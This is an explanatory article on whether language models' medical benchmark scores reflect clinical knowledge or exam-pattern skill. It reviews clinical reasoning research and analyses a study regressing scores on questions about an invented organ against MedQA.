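# Medical benchmark scores of language models: clinical reasoning, pattern recognition, and what correlations between tests can show

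## What medical benchmarks ask and what a high score might mean

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with an answer key. Researchers use it to compare language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by how many questions they answer correctly. The most widely used benchmark, MedQA, contains questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The leading models now get more than 90% of them right. Some researchers read this as evidence of medical knowledge and clinical reasoning, while others read it as skill with the patterns of exam questions. Both sides cite correlations between models' scores on different tests.

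### What the questions look like

A typical MedQA item describes a patient in a paragraph, asks one thing and offers four or five answers. This invented example has the usual form:

> A 62-year-old man with a long history of high blood pressure comes to the emergency department 40 minutes after the sudden onset of severe, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 178/96 mm Hg in the right arm and 142/80 mm Hg in the left. He has an early diastolic murmur at the left sternal border. An electrocardiogram shows no ST-segment changes. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
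>
> (A) Acute myocardial infarction
> (B) Aortic dissection
> (C) Pulmonary embolism
> (D) Acute pericarditis

The answer is B, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. Random guesses among four options would be right 25% of the time, which is the chance level for such a test.

Three other benchmarks often appear beside MedQA. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, describe their formats:

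- MedMCQA has more than 194,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams.
- PubMedQA supplies the abstract of a research paper and asks a question about it, to which the answer is yes, no or maybe.
- MMLU is a general collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its medical part usually means six of them: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology.

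These tests require rather different skills. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, counted an average of 117 words per question in MedQA and 13 in MedMCQA. Thirteen words are too few to describe a patient in much detail, so many MedMCQA questions mainly test whether one knows a fact. PubMedQA is closer to a reading test, since each question comes with the evidence.

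### How an exam score came to stand for medical ability

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) attribute the use of licensing exams as benchmarks to a tendency to treat models as if they were people. Licensing exams are used to help decide who is ready to practise medicine, so it seems natural to give them to models too. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams.

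The strong reading of the scores goes back to December 2022, when Singhal and colleagues claimed in their title that models "encode clinical knowledge". Their model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. Liévin and colleagues list 2023 scores of 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2. They give the human passing score as 60% and the expert score as 87%.

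Singhal and colleagues' results were more mixed than the title suggests. They also had Flan-PaLM write long answers to health questions from the public, and a panel of clinicians judged only 61.9% of those answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. Lightly adapting the model with a few worked examples raised its figure to 92.6%. The record exam score therefore hadn't revealed a large gap in the written answers. Since so few examples closed that gap, the problem may have been more in how the model answered than in a lack of medical knowledge.

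Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, grade models using Miller's pyramid, a scale from medical education that George Miller introduced in 1990. Its four levels are "knows" (recalls facts), "knows how" (applies them to a problem), "shows how" (demonstrates the skill under controlled conditions, for instance on a simulated patient) and "does" (performs in real practice). A written vignette can test "knows how" at best. This matters less for human candidates, because other people watch them examine patients for years before they get a licence. For a model, passing the written exam is evidence of only the first two levels. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that exam success does not reliably carry over to practice.

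### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Critics of the benchmarks often say that models match patterns where doctors reason. Research on doctors makes that contrast hard to sustain.

In the 1970s, groups at Michigan State and McMaster universities watched clinicians and students work with actors playing patients, and asked them to explain their thinking. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews their findings. The doctors formed several possible diagnoses within minutes, then collected information to rule each one in or out. Researchers named this cycle the hypothetico-deductive method. With the man in the example, a doctor might suspect a heart attack, a dissection or a clot in the lung. She measures the blood pressure in both arms because a dissection can cut the flow to one of them.

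Students and experts approached the task in the same way, though experts had better hypotheses. Success on one case was also a poor predictor of success on the next, with correlations between cases typically 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. If doctors had a general diagnostic skill, those correlations should have been much higher. Norman concluded that expertise rests on a large store of knowledge of many kinds, and even wrote that "there is no such thing as clinical reasoning". Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, came to much the same view fifteen years later.

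According to the most influential account, doctors' knowledge takes the form of illness scripts, each a kind of mental story about who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what signs follow. *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen, 1990) built a theory of expertise on these scripts, and *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) set out how they form. Students first learn long causal chains. As they meet patients, they condense these chains into a few summary concepts, and then into scripts that contain little physiology but a lot about what patients with the disease are like. Later, they add memories of individual patients.

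Experts retain their knowledge of physiology even when they don't mention it. Boshuizen and Schmidt asked people at different levels of training to think aloud about a case of pancreatitis and then explain its causes. Experts mentioned less biology than students while thinking aloud, but the overlap between what they said then and their later explanation was 56%, compared with 15% for novices. This suggests that the experts were using causal knowledge in condensed form while they worked. A short answer with no visible steps can therefore rest on considerable understanding, at least in people.

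Psychologists describe the same division as fast and slow thinking. Croskerry (2009), in *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*, proposes that doctors respond quickly and without effort to a presentation they recognise, but need slow analysis for an unfamiliar one. Slow thinking can also overrule fast thinking. For example, a rash may look like shingles at first, until the doctor notices that it crosses the midline of the body, which shingles does not normally do. Fast recognition fails when patients do not have the typical symptoms of their disease. Croskerry cites a large study of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, in which diagnostic errors were ten times as common when patients had no chest pain.

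Researchers disagree about how much fast thinking is to blame for such errors. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argue that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking and come from missing knowledge. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, attributes errors about equally to bias and missing knowledge. Researchers agree more that doctors use both modes. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, suggest that doctors recognise easy cases and test hypotheses on hard ones, where "easy" depends on what each doctor has seen before.

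This holds for multiple-choice questions too. Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, gave clinical vignettes to 20 gastroenterologists and 20 final-year medical students and then asked them how they had arrived at each answer. Two judges sorted the explanations. These are the counts for the five-option questions:

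| Strategy | Specialists (80 answers) | Students (80 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the diagnosis directly, barely using the options | 39 | 15 |
| Worked down a branching scheme of causes | 36 | 28 |
| Tested the options one by one | 5 | 37 |

The participants explained their thinking after the fact, so the sorting is approximate, but the difference is large. It was mostly the students who explicitly tested hypotheses, which is what many people picture when they hear "clinical reasoning".

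Doctors' pattern recognition can also fail in a way that looks rather like the failures critics report in models. Norman describes an experiment in which trainee doctors learned to read electrocardiograms, each with a line about the patient. Some trainees were shown a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker. When a later electrocardiogram showed a different abnormality in a 55-year-old banker, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%, even though the patient's age and job had no bearing on the diagnosis.

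### Four routes to a right answer

If experts match patterns, we learn little from finding that a model does too. It matters more which patterns the model uses and what happens when they fail. A model could reach the right answer to the dissection question in at least four ways.

A model may answer correctly by recalling the item, because the question and its answer were in its training data. It may also exploit the exam format. The difference in blood pressure between the man's arms is a medical sign, but the mention of both arms is itself an exam cue, since question writers rarely include it unless the answer is a dissection or something similar. Such cues are shortcuts that let a model pick the right option without the knowledge the question is meant to test. A model may instead match a medical pattern, as a specialist does who hears "tearing pain to the back" and thinks of the aorta,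 a link that holds in hospitals as well as in exams. Or it may work through the case and find that a tear in the aortic wall would explain the pain, the weak flow to one arm and the leaking valve behind the murmur, while none of the other options explains all three.

The four are indistinguishable on an ordinary item, so telling them apart requires changing the question by removing the options, rewording the text, asking about a disease or organ that does not exist, or describing a patient who does not fit the textbook.

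| Route | Options removed | Wording changed | Facts invented | Atypical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the item | Holds if the model stored the answer itself, falls if it stored only the letter | Falls as the text moves away from the original | Chance level | No help, or the old answer to a new case |
| Exploiting the exam format | Falls steeply | Holds while the cues survive | Above chance level | Holds while the cues survive |
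| Matching a medical pattern | Falls slightly | Holds if the findings stay the same | Chance level, unless the invention resembles real medicine | Falls, with errors towards the typical disease |
| Working through the case | Falls slightly | Holds | Above chance level only if the question or real medicine gives something to work from | Falls least |

These are tendencies, and a real model probably uses a mixture that varies from item to item. Some of the table's cells also need qualifying, because any model that guesses will lose some points when the answer options are removed. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. With four options it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 90% then means that it knows about 87% of the answers, so it should lose only three points or so without the options. A fall of twenty points would need another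 explanation, such as exam tricks or partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two diagnoses, but could not have named the right one unprompted, would also lose points.

Only the column for atypical cases separates the last two routes. Some patients with a dissection feel no pain and arrive after fainting. Anyone who relies on tearing pain to make the diagnosis, including a doctor, will miss them. A model that fails on such a case may still have real medical knowledge that works well for typical patients. How useful that knowledge is depends on how often atypical patients appear and how seriously a mistake would harm them.

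### Reading a correlation between two tests

Much of the argument about benchmarks relies on comparing scores on two tests across a group of models. An example with five invented models can show how this works.

| Model | Test 1 (%) | Test 2 (%) | Test 2 as the line predicts it | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 46 | 40 | +6 |
| C | 70 | 38 | 48 | −10 |
| D | 80 | 58 | 56 | +2 |
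| E | 90 | 66 | 64 | +2 |

Models that do well on test 1 tend to do well on test 2. The correlation, *r*, measures this tendency on a scale from −1 (the points lie exactly on a falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (the points lie exactly on a rising line). To calculate it, we multiply each model's difference from the average on test 1 by its difference from the average on test 2 and add up the products, which gives 800 here. We then divide by the square root of 1,000 × 784, where 1,000 and 784 are the sums of the squared differences on tests 1 and 2, and get about 0.90. Researchers sometimes use only the rank order of the models and write the result as ρ, which is also 0.90 for these five.

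A cross-benchmark regression fits the straight line that makes the sum of squared errors on test 2 as small as possible. For these models, the line is test 2 = 0.8 × test 1 − 8, so a model that scores ten points higher on test 1 is predicted to score eight points higher on test 2. Each model's residual is its distance above or below the line. The squared residuals add up to 144, out of a total variation of 784 in the test 2 scores, so the line leaves 18% of the variation unexplained. The other 82% is R², which equals *r* squared when there is a single predictor.

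Models can score much lower on one test than on the other and still produce a high *r*. These models average 70% on one test and 48% on the other, and taking another 20 points off every test 2 score would not change *r*. With few models, a single one can also change the result a lot. Without model C, R² rises from 0.82 to 0.97. C's residual of −10 could mean that C lacks something that test 2 demands and test 1 does not, that it saw some of test 1 in training, or that it had bad luck with the questions.

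Norman warned that a kind of knowledge may accompany success in human experts only because both depend on some third factor. The same warning applies to benchmark scores that rise and fall together. For language models, an obvious candidate for the third factor is general capability, meaning whatever makes a larger or better-trained model stronger at nearly everything.

### What it takes for a test to be valid

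Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they too measure things nobody can observe directly, which they call constructs. Depression is a construct, and so are diagnostic reasoning and medical knowledge. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its users say it measures. Alaa and colleagues, who want medical benchmarks to meet this standard, explain the idea with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s.

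We can check the questionnaire by seeing whether its scores agree with a psychiatrist's diagnosis or predict later episodes of depression. This is criterion validity, the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For MedQA, the natural criterion is how often a model is right about real patients. Researchers have compared doctors' scores on the human exam, the USMLE, with their later professional success, but those results do not transfer to machines. People who pass the exam have usually also spent years around patients, and that experience may partly explain the link between their scores and how they do in practice.

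Prediction alone is not enough to validate a test. A questionnaire limited to sleep and appetite might predict depression fairly well and still leave out low mood. Psychologists therefore also check whether the items cover the whole subject (content validity) and how the scores relate to those of other tests. A test has convergent evidence if it correlates with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence if it correlates much less, or not at all, with measures of different constructs.

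Correlations between benchmarks are evidence of these last two kinds, and their strength depends on which tests are compared. If MedQA scores track scores on another multiple-choice medical exam, that is weak convergent evidence, because both scores could come from the shared format rather than the shared subject. Agreement with a test that looks quite different, such as free-text diagnosis from hospital notes, would be stronger evidence. For discriminant evidence, MedQA can be compared with a test of another subject. If it tracked a law exam as closely as it tracked diagnosis, it would be hard to argue that it measures medicine in particular. The most extreme comparison is with a test on which medical knowledge should be useless, such as one researchers wrote about an organ that does not exist. A high correlation between such a test and MedQA would mean that the two have something in common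 besides medical facts, but it wouldn't show what that is.

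## A test about an organ that does not exist, regressed on MedQA

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote exam questions about an invented organ and compared models' scores on them with the same models' MedQA scores. A model cannot have memorised facts about an organ invented for the test, so a score well above chance has to come from something else.

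### Building the test

A physician wrote a short description of the Glianorex, a fictional gland in the chest that regulates the emotions. It covered the gland's discovery, anatomy, hormones, receptors, diseases and diagnostic tests. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model was then given its own textbook one subsection at a time and told to write very complicated questions that required several steps of reasoning. This produced 488 four-option questions, 264 from GPT-4 Turbo and 224 from Claude. The models also translated everything into French. The team shuffled the options so that the right answer wouldn't favour any letter.

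One question describes a 45-year-old man who works nights and comes into hospital with mood swings and tremors. He gets little exercise, eats processed food, drinks alcohol, and has a family history of "Emotional Intensity Disease". The right answer is a plan that includes a food supplement, exercise, giving up alcohol, adjusting his body clock and managing stress. Two of the other plans involve surgery or a transplant. Other questions test only factual knowledge of the gland, such as how its blood supply controls its hormones.

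Two physicians who had taken at least one part of the USMLE in the previous five years rated 100 of the English questions. Their average ratings were 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, which Griot and colleagues take as a sign of board-exam quality. But the physicians were rating the quality of the English, on a scale from "impossible to understand" to "USMLE level", so the ratings don't show whether the questions give away their answers.

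### The scores

Fourteen models took the test without seeing the textbooks or any worked examples, and averaged 63.8% across the two languages. The two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on the 100 questions they had rated, about what guessing would give. They said that many questions depended on recalling invented facts and that they had resorted to guessing.

The table combines the questions from both writers. The percentages are calculated from the rounded scores that Griot and colleagues give for each set.

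| Model | English (%) | French (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 70 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 72 | 67 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 68 | 69 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 68 | 62 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 67 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 60 |
| Internist.ai 7B (medically fine-tuned) | 63 | 60 |
| Meerkat 7B (medically fine-tuned) | 62 | 49 |
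| Qwen1.5-7B | 61 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 53 |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so many models next to each other in the table are effectively tied.

The first version of the study, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2024), used only the GPT-4 questions and included no physicians or regression. It reported an average score of about 67% and emphasized how little the models differed. It also found that most models answered most of the English questions correctly and that the misses were concentrated on a minority of questions. This suggests that the models were responding to the same features of the questions, whether exam cues or legitimate hints.

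The later scores are less uniform. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, accuracy in English rises with size from 61% to 68% to 72%. The two Yi models tie, although one is almost four times as large. The 2025 paper still argues that models score well whatever their size, but it also relies on a relation between size and score. Both can be true if every model scores well above chance and larger models tend to score higher.

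### The regression

Griot and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a model's English Glianorex score from its MedQA score. They report R² = 0.5952 (p < 0.01), or an *r* of about 0.77. The line therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation between models' scores on the invented organ. R² describes differences between models, not how any one model produces its answers, so we can't conclude from it that 60% of a MedQA score comes from pattern recognition.

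They cautiously suggest, based on the regression and the better results of larger models, that gains on medical benchmarks "may be partially attributable to enhanced pattern recognition capabilities". In their discussion they go further, writing that multiple-choice benchmarks seem to test the identification of patterns "rather than genuine material comprehension". The regression can support at most the first statement, and only weakly, because general capability would also raise scores on both tests.

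The study does not report the slope, but it can be roughly estimated as *r* times the standard deviation of the Glianorex scores, divided by that of the MedQA scores. The English Glianorex scores in the table have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models*, Griot's doctoral thesis, which includes the study, gives MedQA scores of 48.7% for Mistral 7B and 78.9% for GPT-4, the forerunner of two models in the set. Liévin and colleagues list 86.1% for GPT-4. If the best models in the set scored near those GPT-4 figures, the range suggests a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points on MedQA, and so a slope of roughly 0.2 to 0.35. Ten more points on MedQA would then go with about 2 to 3.5 more points on the Glianorex test.

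The regression uses only fourteen models. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.17 to 0.85. They are not independent, because Internist.ai and Meerkat are both further-trained versions of Mistral 7B and most of the others have a related model in the set. The fit also depends heavily on three models, Mistral 7B at the bottom and GPT-4o and Qwen1.5-110B at the top, which account for about 70% of the variation in the English Glianorex scores. But chance on 488 questions could explain up to a quarter of that variation. The regression can't predict that part, so the underlying relation may be stronger than the reported R² suggests.

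Mistral 7B got 57% on the questions about the fictional Glianorex but only 49% on MedQA. If it could answer 57% of MedQA questions without medical knowledge, it should have scored at least 57% there. The Glianorex questions must therefore be easier to answer without knowledge, so the 64% average doesn't show what a model could score on MedQA with exam technique alone.

### Taking the question away

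To find out what the models were using, Griot and colleagues ran further tests on DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model from March 2025. In one condition they deleted the question and left only the four options. They also compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. These are the averages over both languages:

| What the model saw | Direct answer (%) | Step-by-step reasoning (%) |
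|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Options only | 46.5 | 45.5 |

The model beat chance by more than 21 points when it saw only the answer options and by 45 points when it also saw the question. It therefore achieved nearly half of its margin over chance without the question. With options alone, it scored 47% in French, about the same as in English, so whatever gives the answer away is still present after translation.

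The model may have guessed what the missing question was, or picked the option that looked most like a right answer. One cue familiar to examiners is that the right answer is often the longest. Griot and colleagues found no significant difference in length between the options the model chose and the others, so a simple preference for long answers is unlikely. The model may still have used subtler cues, such as an option that is more specific than the rest or shares terms with them.

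The question itself added another 24 points, which are harder to interpret. Some may come from wording that matches the right option, and some from sensible inference. A reader who has never heard of the Glianorex can still see that a night worker who drinks and doesn't exercise might benefit from changing those habits.

Step-by-step reasoning changed some answers but made almost no difference to accuracy. Agreement between the answers given with and without it was κ = 0.68 in English and 0.65 in French, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If the model spread its choices evenly over the four letters, a κ of 0.68 means it picked the same option on about three quarters of the questions. On the rest, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. The model may have had little to reason from, since many questions depended on facts it could not know.

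Griot and colleagues also read a sample of the step-by-step explanations and found three patterns:

- The model made up facts. In one case it declared an invented scan to be the best test for an invented disease, and this led it to the wrong answer.
- It carried over what is true of real diseases. For example, it assumed that the genetic risk factors of real autoimmune disorders would also apply to "Glianorexiditis".
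- It used exam technique openly. It argued that very specific answers are often right when the others are generic, and once chose an option because it looked the most "constructed".

They don't give counts, so we can't tell how common each pattern was. They say that the made-up facts mostly led to wrong answers and that the assumptions about real diseases often did, so neither looks like the main source of a 70% score. Exam technique might be, but Griot warns in a footnote to the thesis that the text a model writes on the way to an answer need not reflect what produced the answer. The score was also nearly identical without any written reasoning, which suggests that the answers came mostly from something other than that reasoning.

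### Does training on exam questions teach medicine or exams?

Internist.ai and Meerkat help answer this question because both started from the same base model, Mistral 7B. Internist.ai, built by Griot's team, was trained on a mixture of general text, medical textbooks and multiple-choice questions. Meerkat was trained only on multiple-choice questions, some of which came from textbooks. Neither could have learned anything about the Glianorex from this training, but on the English version of the test, Internist.ai scored about six points higher than Mistral 7B and Meerkat about five points higher.

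Griot's thesis reports that the training behind Internist.ai raised the MedQA score from 48.7% to 60.5%, a gain of almost 12 points on real medicine, compared with six on invented medicine. This comparison is in one way better evidence than the regression, because the two models have the same size and design. It suggests that part of what the training taught helps even without the relevant medical facts. That part might be exam technique, but it might also be a better grasp of medical language or of how diseases generally behave. The six-point gain is itself uncertain, because neither fine-tuned model differed significantly from Mistral 7B when both languages were combined.

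In French, Internist.ai scored 60% against the base model's 53%, a slightly larger gain than in English, while Meerkat scored only 49%. Griot and colleagues write that the gains did not carry over to French, perhaps because the extra training lacked French text, but their scores support this only for Meerkat.

Meerkat's result is what we would expect if it had learned the wording of English exam questions. It fits less well with Meerkat having learned general exam tricks, since a habit such as choosing the most specific option should work in French too. But further training in English may also have weakened Meerkat's French, and that alone could have hidden any benefit. The French scores therefore don't show whether Meerkat's training taught it the exam format.

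Griot and colleagues also support the case for format training by comparing Meerkat with Meditron, which was trained on a much larger collection of clinical guidelines and medical articles. They cite improvements over the base model on medical benchmarks of 18.6% for Meerkat and only 4% for Meditron. They argue that if exam questions raise scores more than good medical texts do, the scores may not reflect depth of understanding.

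One problem with this comparison is that Meditron started from a different base model, Llama 2, so the two gains are not measured from the same point. The 4% figure is also uncertain, since Griot and colleagues reported Meditron's improvement as 10.5% in the first version of the study. And exam questions made from textbooks contain medical knowledge as well as the exam format, so Meerkat probably learned some of both.

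A chapter of the thesis comes closer to a fair test, because Griot trained Mistral 7B on several kinds of data and gave each version the MedQA questions:

- Medical texts alone raised the score from 48.7% to 51.7%.
- Structured examples of tasks and answers raised it to 53.8%.
- A mixture of medical data raised it to 55.0%, and adding general, non-medical data to the mixture raised it to 60.5%.

The two-point advantage of examples over texts is within the margin of error and much smaller than the gap between Meerkat and Meditron. Adding the general data produced the largest gain, though the model scored 47.9% with that data alone. These data sets differ from Meerkat's and Meditron's, so the experiment doesn't refute the earlier comparison, but it makes the contrast between exam questions and medical texts look less sharp.

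Griot and colleagues also raise a third possibility, that a model may hold medical knowledge it can't use until it has practised answering questions. Training on exam questions would then raise its MedQA score by making that knowledge accessible. This could explain much of the gain on MedQA, but not a gain on the Glianorex questions, for which the models had no stored facts to retrieve.

### Weak points in the design

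The most serious weakness is that language models wrote the questions. A model that invents three wrong options may make them vaguer than the right one, or less consistent with the case, and another model may use these differences to find the answer. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions, partly to guard against such effects. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, which rules out the worry that a model might do better by recognising its own writing. But the two models may still share habits that give away the right answer.

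They accept that some bias from the question writers may remain, but think it unlikely to explain the whole gap between models and physicians, given how badly the physicians did. This defence is weak, because cues that models notice and people don't would also produce high scores for models and chance scores for physicians. Human examiners could test this by writing a second set of questions from the same textbooks. If models still scored in the sixties, cues in the machine-written questions would be a much less likely explanation.

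The comparison with physicians is also limited. The two physicians answered 100 questions each, which gives their scores a margin of error of about nine points, so they clearly did worse than the models. Why they did worse is uncertain. People answering questions about imaginary hormones may stop looking for clues, and both physicians said they had guessed. Medical students might be a better comparison group, because in the experiment by Coderre and colleagues they tested the options one by one far more often than specialists did. Testing students with a reward for each correct answer would show how well people can score on this test using exam technique.

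The models may not have been doing anything wrong. In one explanation, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the disease was fictional and that it would have to infer the answer from the context and "general medical principles". A doctor faced with a new disease would do much the same. Many of the invented names also contain hints. "Glianorexiditis" sounds like an inflammation, and a hormone named "Neurostabilin" presumably stabilizes nerves. Using such hints is a kind of pattern recognition, but the patterns come from medicine, not from the exam format. The test shows that models can do well without the specific facts, but not that they can do well without medical knowledge or reasoning.

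Griot and colleagues report results by language and by question writer, but not by kind of question. Separate results for the two kinds would help, because a reader has plenty to reason from in a question about the night worker but almost nothing in one about the gland's arteries. High scores on the second kind would be much stronger evidence of exam technique.

The original test also gave models no way to decline a question. In another experiment in the thesis, Griot put 100 of the Glianorex questions into a modified version of MedQA with two extra options, including "I don't know or cannot answer". That option was correct for 162 questions, including the Glianorex ones and others with missing information. Nine of the twelve models tested never chose it when it was correct, and GPT-4o chose it only 3.7% of the time. When the instructions warned that some questions might be incomplete or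 concern knowledge that doesn't exist, GPT-4o's figure rose to 51.8%. So GPT-4o could identify about half of the unanswerable questions, but by default it answered them anyway. A good score on the original test therefore doesn't show that a model takes the Glianorex to be real, since it may just be guessing well on questions it has to answer.

Finally, the models are old. The fourteen in the regression date from 2023 and 2024, and even DeepSeek-V3-0324 is from early 2025. None was trained to reason at length before answering, so the finding that reasoning steps barely help may not hold for current systems. Newer models would be easy to test on the same questions, but the results would be hard to interpret because the questions, answers and textbooks are all online and may be in those models' training data. Griot and colleagues suggest testing models on real clinical knowledge published after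 their training ended. A model could still work out some of the answers from older medicine, but having human examiners write the questions would avoid the problem of machine-written cues.

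## Why the same correlation fits both readings

The argument against MedQA based on Griot and colleagues' regression has the same form as one in its favour. People who trust the benchmark can point out that its scores also rise and fall with scores on other medical tests.

The pattern argument:

1. No model knows any facts about the Glianorex, so scores on the Glianorex test reflect skill with patterns.
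2. Models that do well on MedQA tend to do well on the Glianorex test.
3. When scores on two tests rise and fall together, the tests reward the same ability.
4. So MedQA rewards skill with patterns.

The medical argument:

1. Other medical tests measure medical ability.
2. Models that do well on MedQA tend to do well on those tests.
3. When scores on two tests rise and fall together, the tests reward the same ability.
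4. So MedQA measures medical ability.

Both arguments depend on step 3, which is false. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height does not test vocabulary. If step 3 were true, the two arguments together would also imply that the Glianorex test, which is about an imaginary gland, measures medical ability, because MedQA would reward the same ability as both that test and other medical tests.

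### When a correlation favours one side

A correlation can still be evidence for one reading over another if it is more probable under that reading. Suppose the pattern reading is that models differ on MedQA mainly because some are better at exam technique, and the medical reading is that they differ mainly in medical knowledge and reasoning. Suppose also that, before seeing any scores, we thought there was an 80% chance of a correlation above 0.6 between MedQA and the Glianorex test if the pattern reading was true.

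The conclusion then depends on how likely we think the same result is under the medical reading. Someone who thinks medical ability is useless on an invented organ might say 20%. Someone else might say 70%, because the models that know the most medicine are usually also the largest and best trained, and such models should be better at making sensible guesses about an unfamiliar gland. We can't work out which figure to use from the correlation itself, yet a reader who began with even odds would end up 80% confident in the pattern reading with the first figure and only 53% confident with the second.

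A low correlation would have counted somewhat against the pattern reading. With the 80% and 70% figures, it would have been one and a half times as probable under the medical reading as under the pattern reading (30% against 20%). The high correlation that Griot and colleagues found is only 1.14 times as probable under the pattern reading as under the medical reading (80% against 70%), so it should change our view less than a low correlation would have.

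The medical argument has the same weakness when the other test is also a multiple-choice exam, because we would expect a high correlation under either reading.

In some cases two explanations make exactly the same predictions. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give an example from psychology in which one statistical model explains a set of test scores with a single hidden variable and another explains them with two correlated ones. Both models imply the same correlations between the scores, so they fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

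### Taking out general capability

The obvious common cause of high scores on both tests is general capability. Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores move together among models of equal general capability. If *a* is the correlation between MedQA and the Glianorex test, *b* the correlation between MedQA and general capability, and *c* the correlation between the Glianorex test and general capability, then

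> partial correlation = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

The product *b* × *c* is the correlation we would expect between the two tests if general capability were their only link. The formula subtracts it and rescales what remains.

We know that *a* is about 0.77. Griot and colleagues report no scores for general capability, so *b* and *c* are unknown. Suppose *b* is 0.87. The answer then depends on *c*:

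| Glianorex test with general capability (*c*) | Partial correlation between MedQA and the Glianorex test |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 0.92 | −0.16 |

All four rows are possible, since the other two correlations only require *c* to lie between about 0.36 and 0.98. If *c* is 0.85, general capability accounts for nearly all of the link between the tests, and the regression provides almost no evidence about exam technique in particular. If *c* is 0.50, general capability explains none of the link, and exam technique becomes a strong candidate explanation. The missing figure would be easy to obtain by running the same models on some non-medical tests.

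The choice of those tests affects what a partial correlation can show. The general exam benchmark MMLU is an obvious measure of general capability, but it is multiple-choice and partly medical. A model with good exam technique would do well on it, so controlling for MMLU would also control for some of the skill that the pattern argument is about. A partial correlation near zero would then be compatible with the pattern reading. Tests that require working computer code or free-form answers to mathematics problems would avoid this problem.

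A noisy measure of general capability causes the opposite error. Suppose MedQA and the Glianorex test each correlate 0.9 with true general capability and are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate 0.81 with each other, and their true partial correlation, controlling for capability, is zero. If a fifth of the variation in our measure of capability is noise, its correlation with each test falls to about 0.80 and the calculated partial correlation rises to 0.46, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of exam technique.

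### How much fourteen models can tell us

Griot and colleagues scored fourteen models but don't state how many they used for the regression. With an R² of 0.5952, a p-value below 0.01 requires at least ten models, so fourteen is plausible.

The wide interval given earlier for R² comes from converting the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

> *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

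For *r* = 0.77 (0.7715 before rounding), *z* is 1.02. With fourteen models, the standard error is 0.30, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.43 to 1.61. This corresponds to a correlation between about 0.41 and 0.92.

This calculation treats the models as independent, although most share a family with another model in the set. If one Qwen model scores higher on the Glianorex test than its MedQA score would predict, the other Qwen models probably will too, so they add less evidence than unrelated models would. If the fourteen models provide only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval widens to 0.15 to 0.96. If they provide only as much as five, it widens to −0.35 to 0.98, which includes zero. The formula is rough for such small numbers.

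The partial correlations are just as uncertain. Even with fourteen independent models, a partial correlation of 0.12 would have an interval of about −0.46 to 0.63, and one of 0.78 an interval of about 0.41 to 0.93. Measuring general capability in these models could therefore distinguish the two extremes, but few of the values between them.

### The choice of models changes the correlation

A correlation also depends on how different the models are from one another. Suppose a study restricts itself to models with similar MedQA scores, and let *u* be the new standard deviation of those scores divided by the old one. If the fitted line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation becomes

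> *r*′ = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

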